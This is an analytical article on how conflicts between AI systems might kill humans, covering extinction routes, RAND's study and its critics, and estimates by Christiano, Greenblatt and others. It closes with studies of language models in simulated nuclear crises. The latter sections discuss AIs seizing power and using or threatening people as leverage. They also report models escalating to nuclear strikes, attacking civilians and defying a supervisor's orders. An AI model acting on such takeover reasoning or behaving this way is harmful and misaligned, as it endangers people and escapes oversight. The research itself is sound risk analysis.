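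Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Much other life would presumably die too. Data centres would need more cooling, but their owners could move them underground or pay for the extra power.

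In a war, such gases would be even less useful than a disease. The heat would take years to build up, so it could not win a battle. It would also affect both sides' machines, and the attacker would still face it long after the war ended.

An AI party could dim the sun to weaken a rival that runs on solar panels, but to do serious damage it would have to darken the sky about as much as a nuclear winter would. That would ruin harvests and also cut the output of its own panels. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that reflecting sunlight could cool the Earth relatively quickly, with a wide range of unintended consequences. But offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take a dimming of only about 2%, which would barely reduce the rival's power.

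### Removing the oxygen

Machines do not breathe, and oxygen corrodes metal, so an AI might seem to have a reason to get rid of it. The quantities make this very hard. The atmosphere contains roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg of oxygen. Suppose an AI tried to remove half of it by letting iron rust. In the simplest form of rust, 96 kg of oxygen combines with about 223 kg of iron, so the AI would need

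0.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg × 223/96 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg of iron.

The world makes about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> kg of steel a year. At that rate the job would take some 700,000 years.

Halving the oxygen in the atmosphere would leave people at sea level with about as much as there is today at 5,500 metres. Many would fall ill, but it would probably not kill everyone, since people already live in a Peruvian mining town at just over 5,000 metres.

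Today's steel output may be the wrong measure for an AI with self-copying factories. If production doubled every year, the total would reach 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg in about 20 years. The scheme's deeper flaw is that most iron ore is already iron oxide, which is chemically much the same as rust. Smelting removes oxygen from the ore and rusting returns it to the iron, so the full cycle takes no oxygen from the air except what burns with the coal.

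Fire would not deplete the atmosphere's oxygen either. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would use about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg of oxygen, or roughly 0.1% of the supply. Burning every forest on Earth would kill people through smoke and hunger while the air still held enough oxygen to breathe. An industry large enough to change the amount of oxygen would harm people with its waste heat long before it did so.

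### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the most systematic attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

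A RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes its findings at length. The team considered whether AI might lead to nuclear war by being built into a government's nuclear decisions, by deceiving the people who make them, or by gaining control of the systems without permission. None of these led plausibly to extinction. Even if an AI fired all 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

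Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The team thought that a combination of them could probably be made almost 100% lethal. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an AI would then have to find and kill them in some other way. In the full study, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

Heat-trapping gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The paper called them a true extinction threat but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in carrying it out. An attacker would have to produce chemicals on a huge scale and hide both the purpose and the effects, so the paper considered it implausible that this could happen unintentionally.

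In every scenario, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, avoid detection while persuading or deceiving people into helping, and keep running without human maintainers. On the last requirement, the authors expected that a pandemic on this scale would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI currently depends on. Vermeer thinks that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps by accident.

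Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is not absurd. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people should not give up benefits they care about a great deal to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends AI safety research and measures that would help whatever the cause of a catastrophe, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent heat-trapping gases and improving pandemic surveillance.

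The attacker in RAND's analysis wants to kill everyone and keeps going until no survivors are left. Two AIs fighting over hardware would not have that aim, and would be unlikely to spend resources hunting people on remote islands. This is somewhat reassuring, because RAND's analysis does not treat extinction as plausible unless someone seeks it.

However, a war could combine methods without either side planning it. The authors accept that this would make extinction more likely. For instance, a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal to cause extinction if nuclear weapons also struck the places where people survived. They add that a much smaller population would be more exposed to the next natural disaster. If one AI burned its rival's cities and the other responded with disease, people would suffer both attacks, even if neither AI intended extinction.

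### The Existential Risk Observatory's criticism

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argued that RAND's scepticism was vastly overconfident. It objected, among other things, that RAND's team had tried to predict what something far cleverer than themselves would do, and had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three kinds of attack they had studied.

The Observatory also thought RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's commentary on it, because the report treats two of the three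 routes to nuclear use as serious risks. It did praise RAND for focusing on what an AI could do rather than what it might want.

One reader replied that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious way to refute RAND was to describe a strategy it had missed. The reader also thought the argument about control changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods that could kill everyone, and losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at that. The Observatory answered that losing control would make killing easier, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another and is in no hurry. The reader did agree with the Observatory that RAND had probably exaggerated how much robots still have to improve.

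Asking for an example is reasonable, because nobody can assess a weapon that hasn't been described, and the oxygen calculation shows that an idea that sounds easy for a powerful machine can fail because of simple chemistry. But the lack of an example does not show that the three categories cover everything a more capable system might find.

The Observatory is more convincing on control, though Rotterdam is an example of conquest, not extinction. Most of the people who surrendered survived, and the occupiers wanted their labour. Its argument suggests that in a war between AIs, the worst danger may come after one side has won. During the fighting, each AI has to use its resources against the other. A self-sufficient winner could take its time dealing with humans.

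### Why use a weapon that spares the enemy's machines?

Against a self-sufficient AI, a weapon that kills every human and no machines is a waste. In the earlier example, two evenly matched AIs contest 100 units of hardware, and each loses 10 if they fight. If A also used a pathogen, it would lose another 2 units. The human deaths would not weaken B, so A would still have an even chance of winning. A would expect 50 − 12 = 38 units from the war, compared with 40 without the pathogen.

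The calculation changes if B relies on human workers and A does not. Their deaths might raise A's chance of winning to 80%, and A would then expect 80 − 12 = 68. Killing the humans who support the enemy is therefore one rational use for such a weapon. But bombing a few power stations or chip factories might do as much damage to B sooner and with less risk to A's own side. A would have reason to choose mass killing mainly if B's workers were too many and too widely spread to attack in any other way.

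A could also use such a weapon for coercion. If B cares about people, A can threaten to harm them unless B makes a concession, even if B doesn't need their labour. Nuclear powers have threatened each other's cities in this way for decades. The threat is most useful before the weapon is used, because A has nothing left to bargain with once the people are dead. People could still die if B refused and A had bound itself to carry out the threat, or if the weapon escaped by accident.

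The remaining possibility is spite, which here means accepting a loss to hurt a rival without gaining anything in return. An AI might adopt a policy of revenge to deter attacks, then carry it out after deterrence fails. An AI close to defeat would have little to lose by doing so. However, killing people would hurt the rival only if the rival valued them.

All three motives therefore depend on whether B needs people or cares about them. If it does neither, A gains nothing against B by killing them. A has a reason to attack people if B needs them, and to threaten them if B cares about them. An AI built to protect humanity would be vulnerable to such threats, and also to attacks on its workers while it still relied on human labour.

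A could also want people dead for reasons unrelated to B. If it feared that humans would build another rival, as Soares suggests an AI might, a war would be a convenient time to kill them, since survivors might blame B.

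## Deaths as a by-product of a race for speed and resources

An AI at war could also kill people without targeting them. If it had to outbuild a rival, it might take the farmland, water and electricity that people need, or run so much industry that the planet became too hot for them. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave the main argument for expecting this in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He began by arguing that an AI without a rival could spare everyone while giving up almost nothing.

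### What it costs to spare people

Christiano guessed that an AI that had already taken power would gain very little by letting humanity die, between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever use. Such an AI could eventually collect energy from many stars, so one planet's resources would hardly affect the total.

Soares had pointed out that living things store a lot of energy. He said from memory that burning the life on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, which is roughly right for land. But all the living things on Earth hold only about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the sun in two days, and Christiano called the gain from burning them a rounding error.

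The larger loss would come from delay. An AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach during any delay, but Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the loss is only about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay would therefore lose an AI about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range.

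An AI would need very little concern for people to spare them, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well. He thought an AI might well care that much about the civilisation that created it, since most minds probably don't have simple preferences. He could accept that the chance of this was as low as 50%, but not 10%.

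### What a rival changes

An AI loses far more by delaying when it has a rival. Moving a few days faster than the others could win it a much larger share of resources, even though the AIs as a group would gain almost nothing if they all sped up by the same amount. An AI that would wait a month for people's sake in peacetime might therefore refuse to wait a day in a war. This is why Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

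Human armies have made the same choice. In August 1914 Germany invaded neutral Belgium, with which it had no quarrel, because the quickest route into France ran through it. The German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could finish mobilising.

### Ten days' delay in numbers

Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their resources every 30 days, and one pauses for 10 days to move people out of harm's way. It then has about 79% of its rival's strength (2<sup>−10/30</sup> ≈ 0.79).

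The slower AI's chance of winning depends on how much a lead matters. If the odds equal the ratio of the two AIs' strengths, they are 0.79 to 1, and the slower AI wins with probability 0.79/1.79 ≈ 44%. A small lead may matter much more in some kinds of fighting. If the odds equal the fourth power of the ratio, they are about 0.40 to 1, and the slower AI's chance falls to 28%.

| Length of pause | Strength compared with the rival | Chance of winning if odds follow the ratio | Chance of winning if odds follow its fourth power |
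|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 49% | 48% |
| 3 days | 93% | 48% | 43% |
| 10 days | 79% | 44% | 28% |
| 30 days | 50% | 33% | 6% |

If the winner takes everything, the ten-day pause lowers the slower AI's chance of winning the whole prize by 6 or 22 percentage points. Without a rival, the same pause would lose it only about one part in 180 billion of the prize. The expected loss from pausing is therefore at least ten billion times as large during the war.

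This matters most for AIs that care about people a little. An AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to spare people even in peacetime, and one that valued them at more than a quarter of everything it could own would pause even in a war. For any AI in between, whether people live could depend on whether it has a rival.

The figures assume that resources translate directly into strength, that the pause stops all growth, and that the war comes afterwards and leaves the loser with nothing. Nobody knows how the odds would depend on strength. An AI might also protect people without pausing its growth. If it spent 1% of its resources on shelters and kept building with the rest, its chance of winning would fall only to 49.7% or 49.0%.

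The result also depends on fast growth, because the damage from a pause depends on its length relative to the doubling time. A one-day pause does the same damage if resources double every three days. If they doubled once a year, a ten-day pause would cut the slower AI's chance only to 49.5% or 48%. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, and at that pace a ten-day pause would make no noticeable difference. Speed could still matter for other reasons, such as striking first.

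An AI that paused alone might not save anyone, because its rival's industry would heat the same atmosphere. Suppose 100 units are at stake and each AI values human survival as much as 10 of them. If both pause, people live and each AI has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 + 10 = 60 units to each. If only one races, people die and the racing AI expects 56 units under the gentler rule, so each would rather pause if it could check that the other had paused. Under the steeper rule, racing against a paused rival is worth 72 units, so both race, even though both would have been better off pausing.

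### Taking what people live on

War would also make an AI want resources that it would ignore in peacetime. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put humanity's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. The sun gives off nearly 20 trillion times as much. An AI that expected to surround the sun with solar collectors would gain almost nothing in the long run from taking humanity's share. But an AI at war now could not use collectors it planned to build in ten years, and those 20 terawatts are nearly all the energy anyone has harnessed so far.

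Suppose each of two AIs controls 30% of the world's electricity and people use the other 40%. If one AI seizes all of the people's share, it has 70% against its rival's 30%. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% if the odds equal the ratio of the two AIs' electricity supplies, and to 97% if they equal the fourth power of that ratio. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both have a reason to seize the people's share first. If each ends up with half of that share, the odds are even again, but people have no power for water pumps, hospitals or cold stores.

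Food supplies would fail soon afterwards. Modern farms need diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation and natural gas to make fertiliser, so an AI could cause a famine without taking any farmland. It might also use the land for solar panels. Covering all the world's cropland, about 1.5 billion hectares, would produce very roughly 25 times as much energy as people use today. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every 30 days would need that much in less than five months.

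Deserts are sunnier than most farmland and cover more of the Earth. An AI with time to spare could build its solar panels there, but one in a hurry might prefer flat farmland that already had roads and power lines.

An AI that still relied on human workers might supply only those workers. Governments at war have often given soldiers and munitions workers priority for food and fuel, though they generally tried to keep the rest of the population alive.

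### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This has little effect on the global climate at present, because it averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight. For waste heat to reach a tenth of that, industry would have to use about 600 times as much energy as it does today, which takes a little over nine doublings. That would take more than 300 years at 2% growth a year, roughly the average since the industrial revolution, but only about nine months if energy use doubled every 30 days.

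A planet that receives extra heat warms until it radiates away as much as it takes in. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so the warming in Balbi and Lingam's simple model is

Δ*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × [(1 + *q*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1],

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the starting temperature and *q* is the waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15 °C). If *q* is a tenth, it warms by 288 × (1.1<sup>1/4</sup> − 1) ≈ 7 °C. Starting instead from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates into space, gives about 6 °C. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the real warming would probably be greater.

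Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might be enough to cause global biodiversity to collapse. At about 12 °C, large parts of the Earth could become uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. Industry would have to double only about once more to raise the warming from 6 °C to 12 °C. After roughly two further doublings, the warming would pass 42 °C, and the planet could start to lose its oceans.

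The planet would reach the temperature given by the equation only gradually, because oceans warm slowly. Waste heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by only 2 or 3 °C in the first year. A winner that cared about people might therefore have time to cut its heat output.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors, because much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and efficient panels would add 30% as much heat as reactors or fossil fuels supplying the same power. But panels with a realistic efficiency of 20% would have to cover about 35% of the Earth's surface to supply power equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight, even with no clouds or air in the way. That is more than all the Earth's land, so an AI that relied on these panels would use up the available land,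 including farms, before it could build on that scale.

An industry hundreds of times larger than today's could overheat the planet without emitting heat-trapping gases and without any intention to harm anyone. RAND's researchers judged it implausible that anyone would overheat the planet by accident, but they were considering heat-trapping gases.

However, a short war would not produce enough growth for waste heat to matter. Three doublings in three months would make industry eight times its present size, but its heat would still have little effect on the global climate. People in such a war would die mainly from losing food, water and power. Heat would become dangerous in a long contest that neither side could end, even if the AIs were not shooting at each other.

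### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told several stories about such contests in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that several powerful parties exist at once.

In the main story, companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run with no human input. Each roughly aims to maximise production in its industry. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they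 depend on the companies and can't shut them down. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, then run out. Critch also lists oxygen, though it would be by far the hardest to use up.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The outcome is the same each time because competition rewards whoever produces fastest. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Similarly, making a single company's AI safe would do little, since a less careful competitor would take that company's place. Critch thinks that AI systems need strong preferences against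 harming humanity, and that somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

The stories in the second part of the post unfold faster. In a "flash war", two countries each set up an AI system to detect attacks and retaliate with the country's full arsenal. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version by Critch, people make the final decision, but the faulty system misinforms them and everyone still dies. Better detectors would make this less likely, but the underlying danger is that each country relies on threatening the other with annihilation.

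In the "flash economy" scenario, programmers release software for building organisations that negotiate and trade by themselves. Within five months these organisations do business with almost every major company, and within a year they are giving away houses. In the second year they persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, using lethal drones to pressure reluctant leaders. Three of them then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own as fast as it can in case the others attack later. People die as farmland and water run out.

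Each factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more every day until its materials are gone. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. At that rate, an organisation that paused for a day would have a sixth of its rivals' strength. Its chance of beating one of them would be about 14% if the odds equalled the ratio of their strengths, and less than 0.1% if the odds equalled the fourth power of that ratio.

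Critch wrote these stories to illustrate a mechanism, not to make forecasts. The fast one depends on factories that nobody knows how to build. The three organisations in it never fight, which is its most useful point about the risk to bystanders. They reach the kind of settlement recommended under Fearon's model, but people still die because the settlement doesn't stop the arms race.

### Competition and open war

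*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which Critch wrote with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, includes an example of each. In the peaceful one, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the workforce and the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions. Within a few years, most of the remaining people starve. Nobody sets out to kill them, though the machines do kill people who protest violently.

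In the other scenario, states replace their soldiers with drones and program them to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each response crosses one of the enemy's own lines and triggers another response. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it technically difficult and fear looking weak, and the drones keep fighting as the people they were defending die. The *Taxonomy* counts this as intentional killing, even if nobody wanted everyone dead, because the states did mean to kill some people.

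The difference affects how much time people would have. A company that spares a river in a competitive market loses some profit and can try again next year, and for a while owners, customers and voters can push back. An AI that spares a river in a war may lose everything at once. War also gives each side a reason to seize human property instead of buying it. But war destroys machines too. Two AIs that bombed each other's factories might never build enough industry to overheat the planet, while two that spent years arming in peacetime might.

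### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated these dangers for a world in which misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that seriously defy their developers' intentions, have seized practically all power. He expected about half of the people alive to die and put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He described his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

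Most of the risk in the estimate comes from industrial growth. Greenblatt thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared a little about people or because they hoped for a reward from civilisations elsewhere in the universe that cared about people. He saw a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, which left about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a reason and that it would be enough. After allowing for AIs that cared much more, and for AIs that had no wish to expand quickly, he estimated a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

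He added 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction for AIs that wanted people dead as an end in itself, and 5 for killing during the takeover. In the roughly 75% of cases without extinction, he expected about 35% of people to die on average, which brings the overall expected share of deaths to about half.

Competition between AIs is one of the estimate's three reasons why slight concern for people might not be enough. The other two are impatience and error, so the 20% covers much more than races. If several AIs were in a huge industrial race and could not coordinate, one that protected people might lose a substantial share of its resources. Greenblatt also thought that with more rogue AIs, it was more likely that one of them would benefit from killing people on a huge scale, for example with a pandemic. Rapid growth would happen even if only some of the AIs wanted it, unless the others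 persuaded or forced them to stop.

The 25% and 50% figures therefore average over worlds with and without a race, and the risk in an actual war between AIs should be higher. Greenblatt counted an AI as strongly motivated if it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. In the earlier example, with resources doubling every 30 days, an AI giving up exactly a thousandth could pause for about four hours, or about one hour if the odds followed the fourth power.

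The rest of the living world would be even harder to protect. In the discussion under the post, Greenblatt estimated that moving people into shelters would probably delay an AI by less than a month, but that leaving the Earth intact and growing in space instead would delay it by up to three years, though probably by less than one. Even without a war, an AI with only faint concern for people might keep them alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans. If rival AIs doubled in strength every 30 days, one that fell a year behind would have less than a four-thousandth of the other's strength.

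One reader objected that even a billionth of everything an AI could reach might amount to a whole galaxy, so an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer a galaxy to either. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to make small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faced, and that most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. After further discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity somewhat, to about 35%.

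### Soares and Levin disagree

Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would help them even in peacetime. In a reply to Greenblatt, he argued that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping the people now alive was unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. He made a similar point to Christiano in 2023. People who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering, and an AI that liked something about humans might likewise replace them with a copy that suited it better. Soares also considered the hope of rewards from distant civilisations too specific to rely on. He and Greenblatt agree that people would lose control of the future either way and would at best live something like zoo animals.

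If Soares is right, war between AIs adds little to the danger, because an AI without rivals would take the biosphere and the sunlight anyway. Christiano's argument depends on AIs caring enough about people to spare them when they would give up little by doing so, and on rivals making them give up much more. Both conditions are conjectures about minds that don't exist yet. The arithmetic shows only that, if both hold, the sacrifice required to spare people could grow enormously.

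John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, disagreed with Greenblatt in 2026 for other reasons. Levin expected either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He put the chance that superintelligence would kill less than 1% of people at 63%, and the chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% at 8%. The remaining 29% was for extinction or a few survivors in captivity. If AIs took over, he expected about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

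He argued in part that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, rather than wait to die as a by-product. Either they would defeat the AI early on or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argued that hospitals, power grids and armies keep death tolls low until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compared this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

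The comparison fits a single AI with overwhelming power better than two AIs at war. Human wars have often killed an intermediate share of people. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3% of the world's population and roughly a sixth of Poland's. If two AIs stripped one continent of its electricity and then reached a settlement, their war could kill billions of people and still leave billions alive. Resistance would also work differently, since people could side with one AI against the other, and that AI might arm them. Joining the war might make them targets, however.

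Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its gains and losses as carefully as Christiano and Greenblatt suppose. He argues that when today's AI models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or deliberately malicious persona, and he expects more capable systems to have similar failings. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests and sparing them would have taken few resources.

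## How today's AI models treat bystanders in conflicts

The arguments so far leave open how much weight an AI gives to bystanders. The behavior of today's language models, which can operate computers as well as write text, provides some evidence. These models have played national leaders in simulated crises and chosen targets in simulated wars, and in July 2026 some attacked real outsiders while pursuing another aim. None of these cases was a war between AI parties, and companies have since released stronger models than those used in the simulations.

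### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of eight fictional nations. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even when the scenario began without a conflict. In rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human feedback. The models could choose which nation to attack but not a target within it, so the study cannot show whether a model would hit an army base and spare a city.

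In a later study of 12 models, Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour more likely, as *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. A side could win outright by gaining enough territory.

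Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That count includes any game in which a model threatened to destroy cities, because the threat ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's scale, so the true rate of use may be somewhat lower. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

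The games between copies of the same model offer some evidence on whether similar AIs might find it easier to avoid war. When Claude played itself, one side ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the fifth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than warning that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, but the results suggest that similarity alone does not prevent war.

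### Cities and armies

On Payne's scale, the lower nuclear options hit military targets, and only the highest one destroys cities. At least one side threatened the other's cities in 76% of games, but attacks on cities happened in only three games.

Gemini chose one of those attacks deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been warned in its prompt that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The other two resulted from a rule that simulates accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered tactical strikes "explicitly avoiding population centers", but the rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities. An AI that meant to spare civilians could kill them through a similar accident if it escalated to just short of attacking cities.

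GPT-5.2 often tried to confine its strikes to military targets. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools for winning, and Gemini once threatened to launch everything at the enemy's population centres unless the enemy stopped fighting. In a summary for King's College London, Payne noted that the models expressed little horror at all-out nuclear war, even though the game had reminded them how devastating it would be.

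It is hard to tell whether the models spared cities to protect the people in them. Attacking cities was also the most extreme move and risked mutual destruction, so a model acting only in its own side's interest had reason to avoid it. The rules track territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. Since civilian deaths did not affect the score, any concern for people had to come from the models' training or the wording of the prompts.

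*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured harm to civilians more directly. In 90 simulated crises across three regions, agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose from a list of actions that included attacks on civilian targets. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90.

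Drinkall also scored the models' choices by expected civilian deaths. The average rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late on. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US defence secretary or the president had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The death figures are estimates attached to a list of options, and the models are now old. But the rise suggests that a model can become more tolerant of bystander deaths as a conflict goes on, so a test of its opening moves could miss its worst behaviour.

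### Destroying a country that cannot fight back

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model would kill people when it gains nothing by doing so. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round contest with its rival, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would eliminate Beta and win the game at no risk. In one version Alpha would lose unless it launched, in another the two were tied, and in a third Alpha was certain to win without launching.

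Even in the third version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 of their English-language runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

Opus also held back when the two countries were level, but it launched in 90% of runs when Alpha would otherwise lose. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern for an AI that cares a little about people, which would spare them when it gives up almost nothing by doing so and sacrifice them when a rival might win. This was only a game, and nobody knows whether Opus held back out of concern for people, but its restraint mostly gave way under competition.

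The prompt never mentioned civilians, and a model seemed less likely to launch when it brought them up itself. When Alpha was certain to win, Sonnet used moral words such as "genocide" or "civilians" in 13 of its 30 English-language runs. It launched in 1 of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent points out that this does not prove the words caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

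Language also affected Sonnet's decisions. In Japanese, it never launched when Alpha was certain to win. In a separate test with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. The models that nearly always launched in English did so in every language.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show what models recommend when a war is presented as a game. A military user could present a real war the same way, but an AI making the decision for real might behave more like the models that refused.

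### How much the set-up matters

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much less aggressive answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%. The options did not distinguish strikes on cities from strikes on military forces. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

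Some of the variation looks like role-play. In otherwise identical crises, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. The answers seem to reflect each country's policies, and in a smaller follow-up a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model's choices when playing a country may therefore reflect that country's reputation more than what the model would do for itself. Payne's games are some evidence against this, because each model's distinctive behavior persisted whichever side it played.

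GPT-5.2 took part in the studies by Jensen and colleagues, Payne and Touchent, and its choices depended heavily on the set-up.

| Set-up | What the figure counts | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions about nuclear crises | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Long games without a deadline | Games with a tactical nuclear strike or a more extreme move | 17% |
| Games with a deadline | Games with a tactical nuclear strike or a more extreme move | 100% |
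| One move against a defenceless rival, in English | Runs with a nuclear launch | 100% |

A long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a rate per game tends to be higher than a rate per answer. But the first and last rows both concern single decisions, and their rates are almost as far apart as possible. In Touchent's game, the model was told to win, and the enemy could not retaliate.

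In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that such instructions explain much of the escalation. They ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, with AI players who set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the players' self-set goals or their free choice of moves explains why the results differ from Payne's.

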